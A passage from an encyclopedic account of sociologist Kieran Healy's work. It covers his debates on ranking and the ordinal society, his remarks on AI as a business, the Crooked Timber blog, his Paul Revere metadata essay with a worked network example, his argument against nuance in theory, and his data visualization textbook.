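Fourcade and Healy replied that the law lets insurers keep their old categories, so they have had less reason to change, and that the industry was "catching up fast". They also argued that a price for each group and a score for each person are "two sides of the same coin". This is right mathematically, because an insurer can write a group price as a score that counts only age and gender. But the two may differ politically. Women who pay more because they are women can see what they have in common and object together, while people with the same low score may never find one another. Krippner cited several studies of failed or partial adoption of scoring in insurance, while Fourcade and Healy cited one article, so her view of how far it has spread is better supported for now.

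The argument continued in December 2025 in *Comment and Reply* (Krippner, Brubaker and colleagues 2025), a journal exchange about an article on insurance and credit by Krippner and Dan Hirschman. Fourcade and Healy contributed a comment, *The Duality of Categories and Attributes*. Rogers Brubaker wrote another, and Krippner and Hirschman replied to both.

Several critics asked what anyone could do about ranking systems. Michelle Jackson, who has written in favour of radical reform, saw a choice between working within the system and changing who owns the data and algorithms. Hatim Rahman, who studies online work platforms, wanted more about how workers and marginalized groups use ranking tools for their own ends. Fourcade and Healy accepted that such resistance happens and is needed, but gave two reasons why it rarely becomes a general challenge. People enjoy using these systems, and the systems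 steer behaviour directly, without persuading anyone. They borrowed an example from another contributor, Juan del Nido, who had studied the fight between taxis and Uber in Buenos Aires and asked how a government can ban something the public badly wants.

The geographer Julien Migozzi (2025) asked in *From the subprime to the premium, from California to fascism?* whether the ordinal society might prepare the way for fascism. Fourcade and Healy largely agreed with him. They described very rich "self-organization men" who can bend the rules of ranking systems in their own favour, and who fund elections, lobby governments and buy media companies. They wrote that, seen from the United States in 2025, the future might be "darker, indeed, than we imagined just a year ago".

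This reply fits awkwardly with what they said about resistance. If a few owners hold so much power, their opponents have an obvious target for regulation or taxes. Fourcade and Healy's best answer is in the other symposium, where they note that governments have had little success in curbing technology companies. That is a reason to expect a hard fight, but it doesn't show that opponents would lack a target. Healy sounded less gloomy with Carroll, saying that policy could push these systems in one direction or another and that no way of organizing society lasts forever.

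### Healy on artificial intelligence

Healy has said fairly little about AI, and most of it is about the business rather than the technology. In the 2017 article, he and Fourcade noted that a machine-learning system may select its own prediction rules, and that most of its users cannot inspect those rules. They thought computers had succeeded by getting around the problem of human reasoning, since the new machines needed only "to be able to learn", not to think.

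The political scientist Henry Farrell, Healy's fellow blogger, has taken related ideas further in two pieces that Healy did not co-write. Farrell and Fourcade (2023) treat machine learning as a successor to the sorting that bureaucracies used to do by hand. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea of a coming "Singularity", in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent.

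His longest comments are in the *Mindscape* interview, where Carroll asked what the history of the web suggested about AI. Healy expected AI to follow much the same pattern. He took people's early delight in the web seriously, and recalled downloading pictures of Mars in a friend's physics lab as an undergraduate, just because he could. In the pattern he described, companies then give the technology away, collect information in return and look for ways to profit from it. He expected a few providers to dominate, as Apple and Google do in smartphones.

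It did seem new to Healy that AI companies had trained their models on what people had put on the web for free, and that the models were now filling the web with their own output. Meanwhile, people were moving their conversations to private messages and closed services such as Discord and Slack. If only AI "slop" stayed public, he said, that "might pose problems for this technology in the future", though he was not sure. He and Carroll did not discuss whether AI might escape human control.

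Healy also warned that companies sometimes use the word "AI" to hide human labour. His example was Amazon's Just Walk Out shops, which let customers leave without paying at a till. He said the company had presented the system as AI when poorly paid workers overseas were doing much of the tagging.

In 2025 he and Fourcade mentioned chatbots only in passing. They wrote that platforms "from dating apps to chatbots" sell better service in increasingly expensive tiers, so how much users can do depends on what they pay. They complained that American policymakers could not even imagine a publicly provided search engine or large language model, although public money had paid for much of the internet's original infrastructure.

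## Crooked Timber, public writing and data visualization

Healy was writing for the public well before his first book came out. As Healy (2017) recalls in *Public Sociology in the Age of Social Media*, he started blogging in 2002 with encouragement from the sociologist Eszter Hargittai. He still posts essays, charts and code on his own site. For some years he also wrote for orgtheory, a blog about the sociology of organizations. The best-known site he has written for is Crooked Timber.

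### Crooked Timber

Chris Bertram, a political philosopher at the University of Bristol who had a solo blog called Junius, came up with the idea for Crooked Timber. It is a group blog, a website on which several authors post under their own names. Early in 2003 Bertram was about to become head of department. In *Truckin’*, Bertram (2013) recalled that he could not keep updating a blog several times a week but did not want to give up arguing with the friends he had made online. So he invited the people he most liked reading, and a few friends who had not yet tried blogging, to share a site. Sharing the work also suited Healy, who says that solo bloggers felt they had to write almost daily to keep their readers.

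Crooked Timber opened on 8 July 2003, while Healy held posts in Arizona and Canberra. Its name comes from Immanuel Kant's remark that nobody ever made anything straight out of the crooked timber of humanity. Bertram (2023), in *Happy 20th birthday Crooked Timber!*, names eight founders: himself, Harry Brighouse, Daniel Davies, Henry Farrell, Maria Farrell, Healy, Jon Mandle and Brian Weatherson. He then refers to nine without naming the ninth. The Iraq war, which had begun that spring, affected who joined. Norman Geras, who strongly supported the war, took part in the early emails, but the others decided they could not have both him and Davies.

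Healy announced on his own blog, in a post titled *Crooked Timber*, that the new site had "officially started up". He expected to post the same things in both places while he worked out what to do with the old blog. That day, readers complained under Bertram's opening post, *For the benefit of Mr Kite…* (2003), that the text ran into the margins. Healy replied with a list of the browsers and screen sizes he had tested. He looked after the site's technical side for many years, and Bertram wrote in 2023 that it "would have long since fallen over without him".

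Crooked Timber soon became prominent. In March 2008 *The Observer* ranked it 33rd among the world's 50 most powerful blogs. In April 2011 *The New York Times* included it among seven influential academic blogs and called it "a sort of global philosophical thinktank". According to Healy, it had between five and ten thousand visitors a day from 2006 to 2015. The average visit lasted less than three minutes, and two-thirds of visitors read one page and left. By its twentieth birthday the site had published 12,513 posts and 574,400 comments.

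Between mid-January and mid-September 2013, Healy published fourteen posts, including an obituary of the sociologist of religion Robert Bellah and a complaint about Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in computer. He also defended the political science department at Brooklyn College, which was under pressure to withdraw its sponsorship of a panel on the movement to boycott Israel. Healy called the sponsorship "a simple question of academic freedom" and asked readers to write polite notes to the college's leaders.

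Healy had left Crooked Timber by July 2023, so biographies that still describe him as a member are out of date. Bertram wrote that Healy had kept the site running "long after he ceased posting". The date of his last post is uncertain. He was still posting in August 2015, and the latest of his posts on Bertram's list of favourites, "The Mornings of Kieran Healy, by Robert Caro", dates from 2020.

### Finding Paul Revere

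In early June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Officials replied that it was collecting only metadata, meaning data about a communication or membership, such as who is linked to whom, without its content. Healy first responded on 6 June by posting a passage from Max Weber on how bureaucracies gain power from the knowledge they accumulate.

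Three days later, Healy (2013) answered the officials with a joke, *Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere*. Its narrator is a junior analyst at a "Royal Security Administration" in London in 1772. His superiors want the names of dangerous people in the American colonies, and he has only a table of who belongs to which organization in Boston. Paul Revere was a Boston silversmith who became famous for riding out in 1775 to warn that British troops were coming.

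The analyst's method comes from a 1974 article by Ronald Breiger, a former colleague of Healy's. The method works the same way on a small invented example, in which 1 means a person belongs to a club and 0 means they do not.

| | Chess | Choir | Rowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cara | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Call this table *A*. Its transpose, *Aᵀ*, is the same table turned on its side, with clubs as rows and people as columns. Multiplying *A* by *Aᵀ* compares every pair of people, club by club. For Ann and Ben the sum is (1×1) + (1×1) + (0×1) = 2, so they share two clubs. The full result is a table of people by people:

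| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | – | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 2 | – | 1 |
| Cara | 0 | 1 | – |

The membership list is now a social network. Ann and Cara have no club in common, and the only route between them runs through Ben. Betweenness centrality counts how many of the shortest routes between other people pass through a given person, so Ben scores 1, and Ann and Cara score 0. Multiplying in the other order, *Aᵀ* by *A*, gives the number of members that each pair of clubs shares.

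Healy's real table had 254 people and seven groups, taken from an appendix to David Hackett Fischer's history *Paul Revere's Ride*. Revere had by far the highest betweenness score, 3,839. Thomas Urann came second with 2,185, and Joseph Warren, who later sent Revere on his ride, came third with 1,817. Revere also came first on one of the two other measures Healy tried, and a very close fourth on the other. (The data contained some errors, since corrected, so the published numbers are slightly off.)

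Duke Today (2013) reported that the essay drew 100,000 views on the Tuesday after it appeared. Healy later estimated that it had reached about half a million readers in total, most of them through Facebook. Stanley (2013) of the American Civil Liberties Union recommended the essay in *Simple Dataset About American Colonists Shows Power of Metadata* as a demonstration of how much simple techniques can reveal.

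Healy's example shows that metadata can harm people even though it leaves out what they said. A list of memberships can identify someone who connects several groups, and an agency could then watch or arrest that person.

Healy's example is much weaker evidence of how well such a search would work on a whole population. Fischer chose the groups knowing how events turned out. One of the seven is a list of London's enemies, so the analyst starts with people already under suspicion. Another is the Boston Tea Party, which took place in December 1773, after the analyst is supposed to be writing. A real agency would also have to search ordinary groups such as choirs and chess clubs, and the example doesn't show how many innocent people would score highly.

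The method can also miss leaders. Samuel Adams, a leader of the resistance in Boston, belonged to four of the seven groups, yet he is not in the top ten on any of Healy's three measures. (Duke Today said the analysis had picked him out, but he appears only in the sample rows that Healy printed.) Betweenness identifies people who link groups, and a leader may not be one of them. The finding about Revere himself seems sound. Shin-Kap Han, a specialist in network analysis, had already studied Fischer's data in more detail in *The Other Ride of Paul Revere* (2009) and concluded that Revere and Warren were "bridges par excellence" between parts of the movement.

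Durusau (2013), in *Using Metadata to Find Paul Revere [In a Perfect World]*, objected that Healy had used unrealistically clean data. In real records, the same man might appear as "P. Revere" or "Revoire", or with two different birth dates. The objection is a good one for membership lists but weaker for phone records, which identify each line by its number.

Healy's narrator admits he might find false patterns, but is sure "more and better metadata" would solve the problem. The joke is that an agency can treat its own mistakes as a reason to collect more data. Healy and Fourcade later described a similar "data imperative" in companies.

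### Sociology in public

In 2004 Michael Burawoy, then president of the American Sociological Association, called on his colleagues to do more "public sociology". He distinguished it from professional sociology for other academics, policy work for clients, and critical work on the discipline's own assumptions. In a 2017 essay on social media, published in *Perspectives on Politics*, Healy observed that sociologists had mostly discussed Burawoy's appeal with one another, in journals the public could not read without a subscription.

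Meanwhile, Facebook and Twitter had changed how scholars took part in public life. Healy argued that sociologists were moving from "public sociology", a special activity that a few people took up deliberately, to "sociology in public", in which more and more of them did some of their ordinary work where others could see it. Social media platforms let them reach readers without going through a journalist or publisher. The platforms also made scholars more visible to both friendly and abusive strangers, and made the attention they received easy to count.

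Healy's best example is a chart he made in 2012 of deaths from assault in the United States and 23 other rich countries. He says it took about a bus ride's worth of work, and it contained no new theory. But it stayed online at the same address, free to read, and journalists returned to it whenever there was a mass shooting. Healy concluded that there is great demand for basic data on public questions and that few social scientists try to meet it.

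He advised scholars not to treat publicity as a separate stage that begins after the research. Readers ignore a stranger who turns up only to advertise an article, but pay more attention to someone who has discussed the subject for years.

Healy saw two dangers, harassment and measurement. Harassment was harder to control on Twitter than on a blog, where the owners could set and enforce their own rules. It also fell more heavily on some groups than others, and tended to get worse as a person's audience grew. Universities at first ignored or distrusted blogs, but Healy wrote that once administrators decide online attention is valuable, they will want to measure it, and "once they measure it, they want to rank it". Scholars may then start writing to raise their scores, and their blogs will read like press releases. *The Ordinal Society* makes a similar argument about society as a whole.

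The essay rests largely on Healy's own experience, which was unusual. He himself noted that many writers who found an audience online between about 2000 and 2004 were still prominent years later. He started in 2002, so some of his success may come from timing, which a young sociologist cannot copy. The advice may also be out of date, because strangers are less likely to come across a scholar's work in the private messages and closed services that Healy discussed with Carroll.

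### "Fuck Nuance"

Healy's best-known article on theory, "Fuck Nuance", got its title almost by accident. Steve Vaisey, a colleague at Duke, was planning a conference session against nuance in sociological theory and suggested a paper called "Against Nuance". As Healy (2017) tells it in *A Little More Nuance*, he replied that Vaisey might as well call it "Fuck Nuance", and Vaisey put that on the program. Healy presented the paper in Chicago in August 2015, and *Sociological Theory* published it in 2017.

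The draft of *Fuck Nuance* (Healy 2015) begins with abstraction, which is forming a concept by ignoring differences between things. The concept "furniture" leaves out whatever distinguishes a chair from a table. Every theory is built from concepts like this, so a critic can always say things are more complicated. Healy thinks sociologists make this objection far too often, and that it stops ideas before anyone has seen where they lead.

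Healy attacks what he calls "Actually-Existing Nuance", the habit of adding something such as culture or power to a theory without any rule for how it relates to the rest. He compares this to adding variables to a statistical model just because the fit keeps improving. He does not object to every fine distinction.

Healy identifies three "nuance traps". In the nuance of the fine-grain, ever more detailed description replaces explanation. In the nuance of the conceptual framework, a theorist keeps extending a system until no evidence could count against it. The nuance of the connoisseur is a display of taste in which a critic hints that anyone who simplifies is less sophisticated.

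He argues that nuance of this kind also makes theory dull and deprives sociology of influence. Sociologists like to mock economists for their crude picture of human beings, but economists have been far more successful at getting people to listen. His example is Gary Becker, whose proposal to pay for organs Healy had criticized in earlier work. Becker defined a crime as any action that puts a person at risk of punishment. When the philosopher Michel Foucault quoted this in a Paris lecture, the audience laughed, and Foucault told them that the French penal code defined crime in much the same way.

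One of the journal's reviewers asked for proof that nuance was on the rise, preferably with some bad examples. Healy did not want to pick on individuals, so he counted articles containing "nuance" or "nuanced" in JSTOR, a large archive of academic journals. The share rose sharply across the social sciences in the 1990s, while the trends for "sophisticated" and "subtle" were much flatter. He suggested that as more people do research in a field, there is less room for big ideas, and adding a qualification is easier. The counts show that the word became fashionable, but they don't show which qualifications were useful and which were empty, a difference Healy's argument depends on.

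The sociologist Mark Carrigan was largely persuaded. In *The aestheticised mode of social theorising* (2017), he agreed that nuance does not necessarily improve an explanation, though it may help in a particular case. Max Besbris and Shamus Khan gave nearly the opposite advice to Healy's in the same issue of the journal as his paper. In *Less Theory. More Description* (2017), they urged sociologists to worry less about new theory and more about describing the world. They were not replying to Healy, who wanted better theory and warned against description as a substitute for it.

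Readers of Healy's Crooked Timber post about the draft raised some of the sharpest objections. Rakesh Bhandari brought up a dispute about why some countries are poor. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson give most of the weight to political institutions, and say that a framework with 17 hugely important factors is no framework at all. Jeffrey Sachs thinks geography, culture and policy matter too, and that evidence rather than a preference for simple theories should settle the question.

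This does not refute Healy's argument. Sachs is not asking for the kind of nuance that Healy attacks, because researchers can test whether malaria, for example, helps to explain poverty. But this reply also narrows the argument. Healy's own study of presumed consent depended on the complication that relatives could still refuse. Someone at a seminar who asks "what about the family?" might be raising a point like that or merely showing off, and listeners often cannot tell which until they check.

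Another reader, posting as Ragweed, worried that school administrators build programs on simplified findings, and that these programs fail because they ignore race, culture or disability. People who have seen this happen want researchers to include those things from the start. In applied fields, there is a good case for asking early what a theory leaves out. Healy could fairly answer that the administrators are at fault, but that would not help the pupils.

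### *Data Visualization*

Healy described himself in "Fuck Nuance" as "the sort of person who likes to look at pictures of data". He reviewed the use of graphics in sociology with his Duke colleague James Moody in 2014, and then wrote a textbook, *Data Visualization: A Practical Introduction*. Sources date the first edition to 2018 or 2019. Texas A&M University's library record lists 2019 as the year of publication but has 2018 in the call number.

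Healy (2018) wrote *Data Visualization* to fill a gap between books that explain good taste in graphics and manuals that list commands. He wanted readers to be able to reproduce almost every figure and understand why the code works. He compared many tutorials to a joke about drawing an owl, in which the instructions go from a few ovals and a branch straight to a finished owl.

The book uses R, a free programming language for data analysis, and ggplot2, an add-on for drawing graphs. In ggplot2, the user first states which variable controls which visible feature. For a chart of countries, national income might set the horizontal position of each point, life expectancy the vertical position, and continent the colour. The user then adds layers, such as the points and a trend line. The same few steps produce many kinds of graph, so a beginner does not have to learn a separate method for each.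 Healy recommends typing out the code instead of copying it, and provides a free package, socviz, to go with the exercises.

Paul Cuffe, an engineer at University College Dublin, called the book a "hands-on masterclass". He wrote in *Book Review* that Healy had written it mainly for social scientists but that anyone who works with numbers could learn from it. Korean and Japanese editions followed.

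In March 2026, Healy announced a thorough rewrite of his data visualization book, which he hoped Princeton University Press would publish later that year (Healy 2026, *Data Visualization Second Edition*). A full draft is free online. He updated the code and largely redid the second half, because the software for drawing maps and getting results out of statistical models is now much better. After several years of teaching the material, he also added more on preparing data before plotting it. The later chapters rely less on saving a plot under a name and adding to it, and more on a "pipeline", a chain of steps from the raw data to the finished graph.

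The new edition also discusses why anyone should learn this when an AI coding agent can write the code. Healy accepts that these agents are powerful and does not object to automating dull work. He compares them to power tools, which are useful to people who know how to avoid cutting their arms off. He argues that a person still has to tell good output from bad, which takes "a keen eye for quality and a good nose for error", and that people develop both through practice.

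Most people would agree that users need judgment, but they may not need to get it by writing code by hand. A student might also learn by checking and correcting what an agent produces. Healy's view comes from long teaching experience, but he doesn't compare the two methods.

He also maintains gssr, a free R package for the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their attitudes and lives since 1972. The package provides the survey's data in a form R users can work with directly, and lets them look up the wording of a question without leaving R.
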